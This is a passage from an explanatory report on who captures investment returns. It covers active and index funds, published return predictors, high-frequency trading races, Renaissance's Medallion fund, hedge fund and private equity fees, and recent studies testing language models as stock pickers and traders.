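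Investment style probably explains both results better than luck or skill does. A fund that favours fast-growing companies will rank high while those companies lead the market, and then drop. Of the small-cap funds in the top quarter for 2016–2020, 58% were in the bottom quarter for 2021–2025 and fewer than 3% were still in the top quarter. Luck alone would have spread them much more evenly across the quarters.

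In any case, the test can't rule out skill, because in Berk and Green's model even very skilled managers don't keep beating the index.

Competition removes some bad managers, but slowly. Among US equity funds in the bottom quarter by performance for 2016–2020, 23% merged or closed in the next five years, and the rest went on collecting fees. Among funds in the top quarter, 10% merged or closed.

### Two ways to measure skill

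French (2008), in *Presidential Address*, added up what investors paid to hold US shares between 1980 and 2006, including fund fees, institutions' management costs, hedge fund fees and the cost of trading. He then subtracted what they would have paid if everyone had invested passively. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year.

The total cost of trying to beat the market hardly fell as finance became cheaper. Trading costs dropped from 0.55% of the market's value in 1980 to 0.21% in 2006. But more people invested through mutual funds, so spending on fund fees rose from 0.11% to 0.32%, even though the average fund's charges fell by more than half. Hedge fund fees added another 0.13%. In 24 of the 27 years, the total was between 0.61% and 0.74%.

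Since one investor's trading gain is another's loss, investors as a group earned no extra return on the money they spent on active investing. The spending did make prices more accurate, which helps direct money to good companies. Each active investor pays for her own research but receives only a tiny part of that benefit, so French sees no reason to expect the right amount of research, and he doesn't say whether there is too much or too little.

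In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) found that active US equity funds, taken together, held something close to the market portfolio. Their investors' returns fell short of the market's by about the amount of the funds' costs.

An average can hide some skilled managers, but luck can also make unskilled managers look skilled. If 1,000 managers with no skill each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row. To separate skill from luck, Fama and French removed each fund's average excess return, reshuffled the remaining returns to simulate funds whose managers had no skill, and compared the best simulated funds with the best real ones. They concluded that few managers were good enough to cover their costs. When they added back the expense ratios, they found evidence of some truly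 good and some truly bad managers at the extremes. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, Fama and French expected a portfolio of cheap index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

Fama and French's simulations may be too strict. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that the method can fail to detect skill even when some funds have large excess returns. They also showed that a rival method, which had found more skill, often detects skill when there is none.

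Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, measured skill in dollars rather than percentage returns, by multiplying a fund's excess return before fees by the amount of money it manages. By this measure, the manager of a $10 billion fund that beats the market by 0.5% before fees is more skilled than the manager of a $50 million fund that beats it by 4%, because the first takes $50 million a year from the market and the second takes $2 million.

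By this measure, the average fund gained about $3.2 million a year from its trades. Differences between funds lasted up to ten years. Investors put more money into the better funds, whose managers collected more in total fees, and managers' current pay helped predict their later performance. But the average depends on a minority of very successful funds. CXO Advisory reports that the median fund lost about $20,000 a month before fees.

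These findings can be reconciled. If the manager of the $10 billion fund also charges 0.5%, her investors earn exactly the market return. Berk and van Binsbergen would measure her skill at $50 million, while a test of returns after fees would show none. French's total leaves out her $50 million gain because somebody else lost the same amount.

If active US funds as a group roughly match the market before costs, they can't be taking much from other investors, yet Berk and van Binsbergen find a positive average of $3.2 million a year per fund. Foreign shares may explain part of the disagreement, since CXO Advisory notes that investing outside the US mattered for Berk and van Binsbergen's results. The amount is also small enough to miss, at only 0.32% a year for a fund with $1 billion.

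The two readings differ more about where fees come from than about what owners receive. A skilled manager's fee comes from the people on the other side of her trades, while the median manager's comes from her own clients, who would have done slightly better without her even before fees. Neither manager's clients can expect to do better than they would in a good index fund, so an owner who can't tell the two managers apart loses little by hiring neither.

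### What index funds lose when they trade

French assumed that passive owners neither gain nor lose when they trade with other investors. Pedersen estimates that they lose about 0.24% a year on new shares and later share sales, which would reduce the advantage of switching to a passive portfolio from 0.67% to 0.43%. That loss is almost five times the 0.05% that the average US index equity mutual fund charges.

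Losses from index changes seem to have shrunk. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022) that shares joining the S&P 500 rose an average of 7.4% more than expected in the 1990s, but less than 1% more in the decade before their study. If newcomers make up 1% of the index's value each year, index funds would have overpaid by about 0.07% a year in the 1990s, more than today's fee, but by less than 0.01% more recently.

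This decline happened even as the money following the index grew, which should have pushed prices up more. Competition probably contributed to the decline, since the more traders buy a newcomer's shares ahead of the index funds, the less each can charge. Many newcomers also move up from S&P's mid-cap index, so mid-cap index funds sell their shares just as S&P 500 funds buy them.

The price jump is only part of the cost. Companies usually join an index after their shares have risen and leave after their shares have fallen, and some of that movement later reverses. Robert Arnott and colleagues estimated in *Earning Alpha by Avoiding the Index Rebalancing Crowd* (2023) that an index fund could gain up to 0.23% a year by trading at a different time from other index funds, such as several months later. Arnott's firm designs alternatives to ordinary indexes, so it benefits from such findings. If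 all funds waited, traders would also start to anticipate the new date.

On these estimates, an owner with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund pays $50 a year in fees and loses another $10 to $230 through index changes. This hidden cost is too uncertain to add to the fee as a single number, but it could easily be larger than the fee.

### Whether indexing leaves more for informed traders

As more owners switch to index funds, fewer people research companies, and those who still do might earn more, depending on who switches. In the version of Kyle's model with many informed traders, their total profit grows in proportion to noise trading. If half of 100 informed traders switched to index funds, the remaining 50 would together make about 40% more than the original 100. If noise trading also halved, total profit would be about 30% lower than at the start.

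French found that individuals directly held 47.9% of US shares in 1980 but only 21.5% in 2007. He argued that if professionals make their money from amateurs' mistakes, more professionals must now be competing for fewer mistakes. Indexing was only part of the reason for the decline in direct ownership, since much of the money went to active funds.

There is also evidence that competition has weakened. *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (2025), by Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche, estimates that when some investors become less sensitive to prices, others trade more aggressively, but this offsets only about two-thirds of the change. The paper estimates that 20 years of growth in passive investing made demand for individual shares about 11% less responsive to price. When few investors react to a wrong price, it can move further from the share's value, which leaves more profit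 for anyone who notices.

Jeffrey Coles, Davidson Heath and Matthew Ringgenberg reached a different conclusion in *On Index Investing* (2022). They studied shares whose index ownership rose for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. People looked up less information about those companies and analysts wrote fewer reports, but prices remained just as informative. Grossman and Stiglitz's theory would predict this if investors stop doing research until it is as profitable as before for those who continue.

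The two studies measure different things, and prices could become less responsive to trading without becoming less informative. The fund records show little sign of easier profits. Index funds held about half of US fund assets in 2025, but that year was the fourth-worst for active large-cap funds in SPIVA's 25-year history. Morningstar's ten-year success rate rose from 21% at the end of 2025 to 25% in June 2026, but six months is too short to show a trend. Hedge funds and trading firms, which the scorecards don't cover, could also be taking any extra profit.

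## The returns of informed traders

Some hedge funds and trading firms have earned far more than any fund in the scorecards, and a few have done so for decades. How long an advantage lasts seems to depend mostly on how hard it is to copy. Anyone can copy a trading rule published in an academic journal, but few people outside the hedge fund company Renaissance Technologies know how its best fund trades.

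### Published signals

Finance researchers have found many characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to the company's assets or a strong rise over the past year. To test one, a researcher ranks shares by the characteristic, calculates the return on the top fifth, and subtracts the return on the bottom fifth, which a real trader would sell short. Once a journal publishes the result, any trader can use it, so publication is close to an experiment in what happens when an informed trader's knowledge becomes freely available.

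McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. During the years the original studies covered, trading on the average predictor earned 0.58% a month. The return was 26% lower than this between the end of a study's data and its publication, a gap of almost five years on average, and 58% lower after publication. For a trader with $1 million of shares bought and $1 million sold short, the monthly profit would have fallen from about $5,800 to $4,300, and then to about $2,450.

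The years between the end of a study's data and its publication help to separate luck from competition. Researchers who try hundreds of characteristics will find some that worked by chance, and those should stop working as soon as the data end, whether or not anyone reads the paper. Competition from readers should mostly come after publication. Some traders will have seen early drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop in returns before publication as the most that luck could explain. They attribute at least the other 32 points to people trading on the research.

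When McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month, publication was associated with a 53% drop in returns. This comparison accounts for cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds over these decades, which might have weakened all predictors together. After publication, trading in the relevant shares rose, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares that the predictor ranked worst. Returns fell less where copying was expensive or risky, as with shares that few people trade.

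Copying also took time. In the first two years after publication, returns stayed roughly where they had been just before it, then fell further in the third and fourth. McLean and Pontiff warn that the estimates for single years are imprecise.

*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) attributes even less of the decline to luck. Returns took about ten years after the end of a study's data to fall by the full 50%, whereas they should have dropped within months if luck were the main cause. The paper estimates that 38 percentage points of that fall came from a real decline in the returns investors could expect, which leaves about 12 for luck. By these two estimates, luck explains between about a quarter and a little under half of the decline.

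*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) makes the split look less certain. It studied 72 predictors and also found that their returns, measured relative to risk, halved after publication. The best guide to how much a predictor's returns would fall was its year of publication, with the loss growing by 5 percentage points for each later year. Faster copying could explain this, but so could researchers using better computers to find more patterns that arose by chance.

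The returns might also have been a reward for risk rather than a rent. The economist John Cochrane argued that such a reward should survive publication, because investors who avoid a risky share have no reason to buy it when they read that it pays more. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) tested this by grouping predictors by the theory behind them. Returns fell by about half after publication for every kind of theory, including those based on risk. So most of the supposed rewards for risk were probably either luck or mistakes in prices that other traders then corrected.

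The 0.24% a month that remained after publication is not all profit either, because it is measured before trading costs. If trading cost 0.2% a month, the profit after costs would have dropped from about 0.38% to less than 0.05%, or by almost 90%. Much of the remaining return may only cover the expense of earning it, as Grossman and Stiglitz's theory would predict. The people on the other side of the trades keep the money that traders no longer make, though most of them don't know they used to lose it.

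### Speed

News that everybody sees at the same moment can still produce a profit for whoever acts first. Suppose the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago. For a few thousandths of a second, somebody in New York is still offering an S&P 500 ETF at the old price, and the first trader to reach the exchange can buy it and sell at a profit. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*, and the main competitors for it are high-frequency traders, firms whose computers react to prices in tiny fractions of a second.

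Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this trade in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical opportunity lasted fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the profit on each one stayed about the same. They estimated that the trade was worth about $75 million a year.

They blame exchanges for handling orders one at a time, in order of arrival. If ten identical firms react to the same news with the same equipment, one of them gets all the profit and the other nine get nothing. A firm can't win by accepting a smaller profit, as a bidder in an auction can, so firms compete on speed instead.

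Ordinary exchange records don't show these races because they leave out failed orders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest UK companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed orders. There were 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. When one order succeeds and others fail moments later, the traders were probably racing.

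The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5–10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading in these shares, but the average race was worth only about £2. In a fifth of races, the winner's trade was losing money a second later.

If each race is worth £2, races in the FTSE 100 would be worth about £27 million a year on this exchange. If all firms were equally fast and competing cost £5 million a year, five firms could enter and roughly break even. If the equipment became ten times cheaper, about fifty firms could enter, and together they would still spend almost £27 million. Other investors would lose as much as before, because the prize is fixed and more entry changes only how firms divide it and how much of it they spend. In Kyle's model, by contrast, cheaper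 information brings in more informed traders but reduces the total they take.

Firms spend large sums on trading speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim cite Spread Networks, which spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round-trip time from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Microwave links soon overtook it. Aquilina and colleagues also list undersea cables, space on the rooftops of exchanges and, by 2021, dedicated satellite links. It is hard to see who besides the fastest traders benefits when a price becomes correct a few millionths of a second sooner.

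But firms don't spend the whole prize competing for it, because some are faster than others. In London, the top three firms won about 55% of the races and the top six won 82%. A firm that expects to lose most races has little reason to enter, so the leaders can keep part of their winnings.

In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) found that such leads can last. They studied 16 high-frequency firms that traded 25 large Swedish shares between 2010 and 2014. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 millionths of a second to about 10. The industry's total revenue started at about 166,000 kronor ($21,000) a day and rose slightly, whereas it should have shrunk as the industry matured if competition had worked as it does among ordinary dealers. Firms traded more but earned less on each krona traded, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

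The same firms also tended to stay ahead. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next. Revenue was about as concentrated as if three equal firms had shared all of it. New entrants were slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

A firm's speed rank mattered more than its absolute speed. The Stockholm exchange twice offered faster connections, and the firms that then moved up the speed ranking improved their results compared with those that moved down. Only seven firms changed rank, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

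The Swedish data include revenue but not costs, so they don't show profit. In the public accounts of five large trading firms, Baron and colleagues found no sign that higher revenue went with higher costs. Five firms are too few to settle the matter, but this suggests that the fastest firms earn a lasting rent while slower ones spend money on races they mostly lose. If so, competition dissipates only part of the rents.

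The cost to any one investor is small. Aquilina and colleagues estimate it in London at about 0.005% of the value traded, or about $5 on a $100,000 purchase of shares. In Sweden, high-frequency firms' entire trading revenue, including income from sources other than races, came to between $1 and $4 for every $100,000 that others traded. A passive owner with $1 million who trades 5.3% of it a year, the average in Pedersen's estimates, would lose less than $3 a year at the London rate. Aquilina and colleagues put the total across the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year, but they extrapolated this from a few weeks in London.

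Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges hold an auction at short intervals, for example ten times a second, and treat all orders within an interval as simultaneous. Traders who have seen the news would then compete on price instead of speed. They would bid the mispriced ETF up to its new value, so the seller would keep the rent that the fastest trader now takes. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

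### Secrets that stop working at scale

The mathematician James Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund began in 1988. CXO Advisory, summarising a paper by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, gives its average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) presents 66.1% as a compound growth rate, but it is a plain average, and the compound rate was 63.3%. (A fund that gains 100% one year and 20% the next has an average return of 60% but grows by only about 55% a year.)

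Luck can't plausibly explain this record. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund never had a losing year before fees in those 31 years. A fund with an even chance of a gain each year would have about a one in two billion chance of matching that. The returns don't look like a reward for ordinary market risk either, since The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* reports that the fund tended to move against the market.

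The advantage on each trade may be tiny. Robert Mercer, who used to co-lead the company, said it was right 50.75% of the time. If each trade wins or loses $100, the average gain is $1.50. A million independent trades a year would then earn about $1.5 million, with a standard deviation of $100,000, so a losing year would be almost impossible. The same arithmetic suggests why the strategy can't absorb much money. If larger orders moved prices enough to add $1.50 to the cost of each trade, they would eliminate the profit.

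Medallion charges 5% of assets and 44% of profits. On a gross return of 66.1%, those terms would leave investors 34.2%, but their average net return was higher because the fund charged less in its early years. Investors kept about 59% of the gross return, a much smaller share than index fund investors keep, but still became far richer than index investors. The market returned 10.0% a year over the same period, so Medallion's investors also kept about half of the return above the market's.

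Berk and Green's theory implies that Medallion's outside investors should have kept none of its excess return, because new money should have come in until that return was gone. Medallion refused the money, which traders can do if they have a good enough secret and enough savings to work without a principal. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* says that the fund closed to outside investors in 2005. The 7 Circles adds that it now serves only employees and appears to pay out large sums each year to keep its size constant. So the fee is now a payment from employees to their own company, and outsiders can't buy a share of the return at any price.

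The fund's size limit also slows the growth of its owners' wealth. Press reports usually put Medallion at about $10 billion. If that sum had compounded at 39.2% from 2005, it would have passed $7 trillion by 2025, but the whole company managed only $41 billion in early 2025. By CXO Advisory's figures, $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million before fees by 2018, but investors as a group could never have reinvested their profits on that scale. Medallion's owners earn perhaps $6.6 billion a year before fees, and they have to invest most of it elsewhere, at more ordinary returns.

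Renaissance has not reproduced Medallion's advantage even for its own clients. Outsiders can invest in its other, larger funds, but Cornell called their returns "relatively mundane", according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*. The gap can be small in a good year. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that the institutional equities fund gained 21.5% in 2016, when Medallion gained 25%. But the same fund was up only 2.34% for the first eleven months of 2025, even after gaining 12.65% in November, according to Taub's *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (2025).

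Most of what outsiders know about Medallion's returns comes from Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), and the fund publishes no accounts to check them against. The returns also depend on borrowing. A US Senate investigation found in 2014 that Renaissance had traded through bank options that let it borrow far more than the usual limits allow. A 66% return on the fund's own money therefore implies a much lower return on the shares it traded.

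Jane Street and Citadel Securities trade mainly with their own money, so they have no fund investors to share the gains with. Jane Street's net trading revenue was $20.5 billion in 2024, almost twice the 2023 figure, and another $17.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Citadel Securities' revenue rose from $6.3 billion in 2023 to $9.7 billion in 2024. Their combined 2024 revenue was about six times what Aquilina and colleagues estimate for latency races in stock markets worldwide, so most of it must have come from other sources.

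Not all of this revenue is rent. Both firms are market makers, and part of their revenue pays for that service. They also pay for staff, equipment and capital. And 2024 and 2025 were busy years in many markets, which raises revenue even if competition is getting tougher. Still, there is no sign in the figures that rivals are taking the business away.

Rivals can obtain a secret by hiring the people who know it. In 2024 Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had moved there, accusing them of taking a strategy for trading Indian options. The strategy had earned about $1 billion in 2023, and Jane Street alleged that this profit fell by half soon after the traders left. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the parties settled. India's market regulator later accused Jane Street of manipulating a share index, which the firm denies. If the regulator is right, some of Jane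 Street's profit in India came from moving prices rather than from knowing more than other traders.

### What investors in private funds keep

Most hedge funds do take outside money, and traditionally charge 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits. In *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (2020), Itzhak Ben-David, Justin Birru and Andrea Rossi found that incentive fees took about 50% of total profits over 22 years, although the average contract set a rate close to 20%. After both incentive and management fees, investors received 36 cents of each dollar earned above the return on safe assets.

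The main reason is that managers share in gains but not in losses. Suppose an owner puts $1 million into each of two hedge funds that charge 20% of profits. One gains $200,000 and the other loses $100,000, so the owner has made $100,000 before fees. The first manager collects $40,000 and the second collects nothing, so incentive fees take 40% of the owner's combined profit. If the second fund had lost $150,000, the fees would have taken 80%.

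Most contracts include a *high-water mark*, so a manager who loses money must earn it back before charging an incentive fee again. If the second fund gains $100,000 the next year while the first breaks even, the owner pays no further incentive fee. Over the two years, she has paid $40,000 on a profit of $200,000, or 20%. But suppose she withdraws from the losing fund, or its manager closes it, and a new fund earns her the $100,000. The new manager has no losses to make up and charges $20,000, so she has paid $60,000 in total, or 30%. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi found that investors often lost this protection, because they moved their money towards recent winners and because managers closed funds that were far below their high-water marks.

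This is another case of limited liability, except that many hedge fund managers have the money to refund part of their fee after a loss. A contract could require this, but few managers agree to it. An owner can avoid part of the problem by keeping her money in one firm that runs many strategies, because the firm subtracts losses from gains before it charges an incentive fee.

The largest multi-manager firms, such as Citadel and Millennium, work in this way. But many of them replace the fixed management fee with *pass-through charges*, which make clients pay the firm's actual costs, including traders' bonuses. If one team gains $200,000 and another loses $100,000, the firm still pays the winning team its bonus, without deducting the other team's loss, and charges it to clients. Clients therefore still pay for the lack of offsetting, but through expenses instead of the fee.

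Pass-through charges can be large. If a fund earns 15% before charges, passes on costs of 7% and takes 20% of the rest, its clients receive 6.4%, or 43% of the gross return. BNP Paribas estimated that clients of funds with pass-through charges kept 41% of the gross return in 2023, down from 54% in 2021. Clients have accepted this because many of these funds still did well after charges. A good part of the charges goes to traders with strong records. Firms bid against each other for these traders, which raises their pay at the clients' expense.

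LCH Investments, which invests in hedge funds, estimated in 2024 that managers had taken 49% of gains since 1969 in fees, or about $1.8 trillion out of $3.7 trillion. Its estimate that investors kept 51% is higher than Ben-David, Birru and Rossi's 36%, probably in part because LCH, unlike them, counts the whole gain, including what investors could have earned on safe assets. Medallion took a similar share of its gains, about 41%, so the share taken in fees is a poor guide to whether investors did well.

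Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and sell them several years later. In *An Inconvenient Fact* (2020), Ludovic Phalippou found that since at least 2006 their investors had earned about 11% a year after fees, roughly the same as from comparable public shares. He estimated that managers had collected $230 billion in performance fees over the same period. A fund that charges 2% a year and 20% of the remaining profit has to earn almost 16% a year before fees to leave its investors 11%. On these figures, managers earned higher returns than public shares before fees, but kept all of the difference as fees.

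Defenders of private equity point to its earlier record. Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan found in *Private Equity Performance* (2014) that the average US buyout fund had beaten the S&P 500 by more than 3% a year after fees. But they later found that funds started after 2005 had done about as well as public markets, so the two sides disagree less about recent funds than about how to describe the whole history. The comparison also depends on the index, because private equity funds often buy smaller companies, and a fund that beats the S&P 500 may still trail an index of small companies' shares.

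Even if these funds match the index, the comparison may overstate their performance. Borrowing makes the companies riskier, so a passive portfolio with the same risk should have earned more than the index. Investors also can't sell easily, and fund managers estimate the companies' values until the companies are sold, which hides some of the changes in value. But some investors pick better managers than others, and the average return is a poor guide to the returns of those who gained early access to the best ones.

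The gains ended up in different places depending on what other traders could copy:

| Source of advantage | Cost of copying | How long it lasted | Who kept the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published predictors | almost nothing after publication | more than half gone after publication, over several years | increasingly, the investors on the other side of the trades |
| Speed | high, and firms must pay again whenever a rival gets faster | no decline in industry revenue over five years in Sweden | the fastest firms, after paying for cables, links and equipment |
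| Medallion's models | unknown, since no rival is known to have copied them | more than 30 years | employees, and outside investors until 2005 |
| Jane Street's and Citadel Securities' trading | the pay needed to hire people who know the strategies, plus technology and capital | revenue still growing in the latest figures above | the firms' owners and staff |
| Hedge fund managers' skill | low for simple strategies, high for traders with strong records | varies widely between funds | managers and traders took about half of all gains |
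| Private equity | low for borrowing, high for access to good deals | above-market returns until about 2005, little since | mostly managers, for funds started since then |

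## Studies of AI in investing

AI could make many more investment skills as easy to copy as a published trading rule. A machine can learn from a fund manager's past trades, and anybody can pay a small fee to use a model that reads company news.

### Predicting fund managers' trades

Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, tested how well a simple model can predict what fund managers will do. They collected the holdings of 1,706 actively managed US equity funds from 1990 to 2023. For each stock a fund held, the model predicted whether the manager would buy, sell or hold over the next quarter. A rise of at least 1% in the number of shares held counted as buying, a fall of at least 1% as selling, and anything smaller as holding.

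The model was a neural network for sequential data. It used the fund's size, recent returns and flows of investors' money, along with each company's size, valuation and recent share price. It also used interest rates, the behaviour of similar funds, and the number of shares the fund had held in up to six earlier quarters. It trained on five years of a fund's history, then made predictions for the next two.

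The model's predictions of what managers would do were right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing whatever the manager had done most often during the training period. Managers who had long tenures or ran several funds were easier to predict, while those with more of their own money in the fund were harder.

Cohen and colleagues then sorted managers into five groups by how predictable they were. Over the next year, the least predictable group beat other funds in the same category by 0.36%, and the most predictable group trailed by 0.42%. Within each fund, the holdings that the model got wrong returned 7.98% a year on average, and those it got right returned 7.07%. The trades that are easiest to copy therefore seem to earn lower returns.

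Predicting the direction of a trade is also much easier than reproducing a fund's return. Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, called it a necessary first step towards predicting how much managers trade and when. Suppose a manager spends $100,000 on share A, whose price doesn't change, and $900,000 on share B, which rises by 10%. She makes $90,000. Someone who correctly predicts that she will buy both, and puts $500,000 into each, makes only $50,000. He makes even less if he buys B later in the quarter than she does, after part of the rise. The 71% figure also gives small holdings as much weight as large ones, and the model was less accurate on the largest.

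The model's accuracy also includes correct predictions that a manager will leave holdings unchanged. Reuter asked ChatGPT to criticise the paper, and one of its questions was how much of the accuracy came from these predictions. Some of it may come from how the data were assembled. Some funds reported their holdings only twice a year, and Cohen and colleagues filled the gaps with the last known figures. Such a fund would appear to change nothing every other quarter, and a model could learn that pattern without learning anything about the manager.

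Reuter wasn't convinced that unpredictable managers do better because they are more skilled or work harder. When investors keep moving money in and out, a fund may have to trade in predictable ways that also hurt its returns. A manager who drifts into a different investment style may be harder to predict and may earn more only because that style did well. The February 2026 version of the paper partly answers the second objection by adjusting for common styles, and it still finds a gap of about 0.8% a year between the most and least predictable groups.

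Cohen and colleagues expect tools like theirs to shift pay from unskilled managers to skilled ones. In their theory, investors see how much a manager trades but can't tell routine trades from skilled ones, so an unskilled manager can earn an information rent by making routine trades. Suppose half of managers add $2 million a year and the other half add nothing. While investors can't tell them apart, competition sets everyone's pay at $1 million. Once AI identifies the routine trades, the skilled managers get $2 million and the others get nothing.

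The investors in this example pay the same total as before. The unskilled managers' rent goes to the skilled managers, because investors compete for skilled managers as they do in Berk and Green's model. Reuter adds that fund companies already have private records of why their managers trade and how each trade turned out. Outsiders with AI tools may mostly be catching up with what employers know.

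### Trading on the news

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 US companies and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines appeared between October 2021 and May 2024, after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 was very good at judging the market's first reaction, but that reaction came too quickly to trade on. Prices then tended to drift in the same direction for another day or two. Buying shares with good overnight news and selling short those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

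Few investors could have kept much of this profit. The strategy replaced almost all its holdings every day, so its daily turnover was about 190% of the portfolio, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If buying and later selling a share costs 0.1% of its value, trading costs about 0.19% of the portfolio a day. If it costs 0.2%, trading costs about 0.38% a day, which is more than the whole profit.

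The strategy's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) also fell over time, from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices became more accurate as more investors used language models. But ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain most of the drop from 2021 to 2022. The first and last periods are also so short that, by a rough calculation, their Sharpe ratios differ by only about two standard errors. Lopez-Lira nevertheless thought the basic strategy had probably stopped working, according to i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*.

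A more recent experiment found a large profit in the shares of big companies, where one would expect competition to be toughest. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, had a language model search the web every night and score each of the roughly 1,000 largest US companies. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the 20 shares with the highest scores returned about 50%, while the index returned about 26%. The risk-adjusted lead was 0.184% a day, and trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of it.

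Luck alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. But nine months of data is too little to estimate the gap precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.33% a day. The result also depends on buying only the top 20 shares. The gap shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included more high-scoring shares, and the lowest-scoring shares did about as well as the market. This is still the best evidence so far that a widely available model can find excess returns, because Chen and Pu recorded every score before anybody knew the outcome.

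### When the model already knows the answer

Most tests of AI traders use old data, and the model's training text may cover the same events. During the pandemic, for example, Kodak's share price rose by about 318% in a day after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. A model that memorized the jump in training will seem to have predicted it.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training ended, its guesses had no clear relationship to what happened.

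However, memory doesn't explain all the returns in such tests. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before each test date with versions also trained on later text. Training on later text raised the trading returns of three models by about 10% to 65%, but a fourth showed no such pattern.

Researchers can also accidentally let a test use information that wasn't available at the time of the trade. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good earnings news and sells it short after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices set before the news. When it traded at the next morning's opening price instead, it lost 0.07% per trade.

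Hiding company names removes only some of the cues that trigger a model's memory. Testing a model only on events that happened after its training avoids the problem entirely but leaves little data, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out.

### Trading contests

Contests between AI traders have mostly been too short to separate skill from luck. *StockBench* (2025) tested models on four months of data from after their training. Most beat a portfolio that simply held the shares, but that portfolio returned only 0.4%, and several of the better models returned a little over 2%. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models trade live for 50 days, and those that did well in one market didn't necessarily do well in another. *LiveMACE* (2026) ran five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for about 30 days with simulated money.

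Suppose an AI trader's returns typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points over a year. In one month, luck alone would often put it 4 points ahead or behind, so it would need a lead of almost 9 points to pass the usual test for skill. A trader skilled enough to beat the market by 10 points a year would on average be less than 1 point ahead after a month.

Wang tried to get around this by running 91 simulations in which six small and mid-size models traded shares of large US companies in the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points, so a ranking based on one run of each model would have been mostly noise.

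None of the 91 runs earned a statistically significant excess return. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 would mean no skill. Two of the models earned just as much when Wang removed their headlines.

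*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reaches a similar result for Chinese shares. One model's stock-picking added roughly nothing and the others' lost money.

These tests can't rule out a small advantage, and Wang didn't include the most capable models. Chen and Pu's model could also search the web, whereas Wang's models saw only a few headlines per company and a set of price statistics. Both results may be right if the advantage comes from finding information that isn't in a standard news feed.

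### Hedge funds that adopted AI

In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) inferred hedge funds' use of AI from their holdings, because the funds rarely disclose how they trade. The researchers had ChatGPT read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and answer 14 questions, such as whether the company expected to hire more people. They counted a fund as relying on AI if the answers helped explain its trades beyond what ordinary financial data could explain. By this measure, 21% of hedge fund companies were using generative AI in 2022 and close to 60% in 2024. A survey of 33 of the companies gave almost the same figures.

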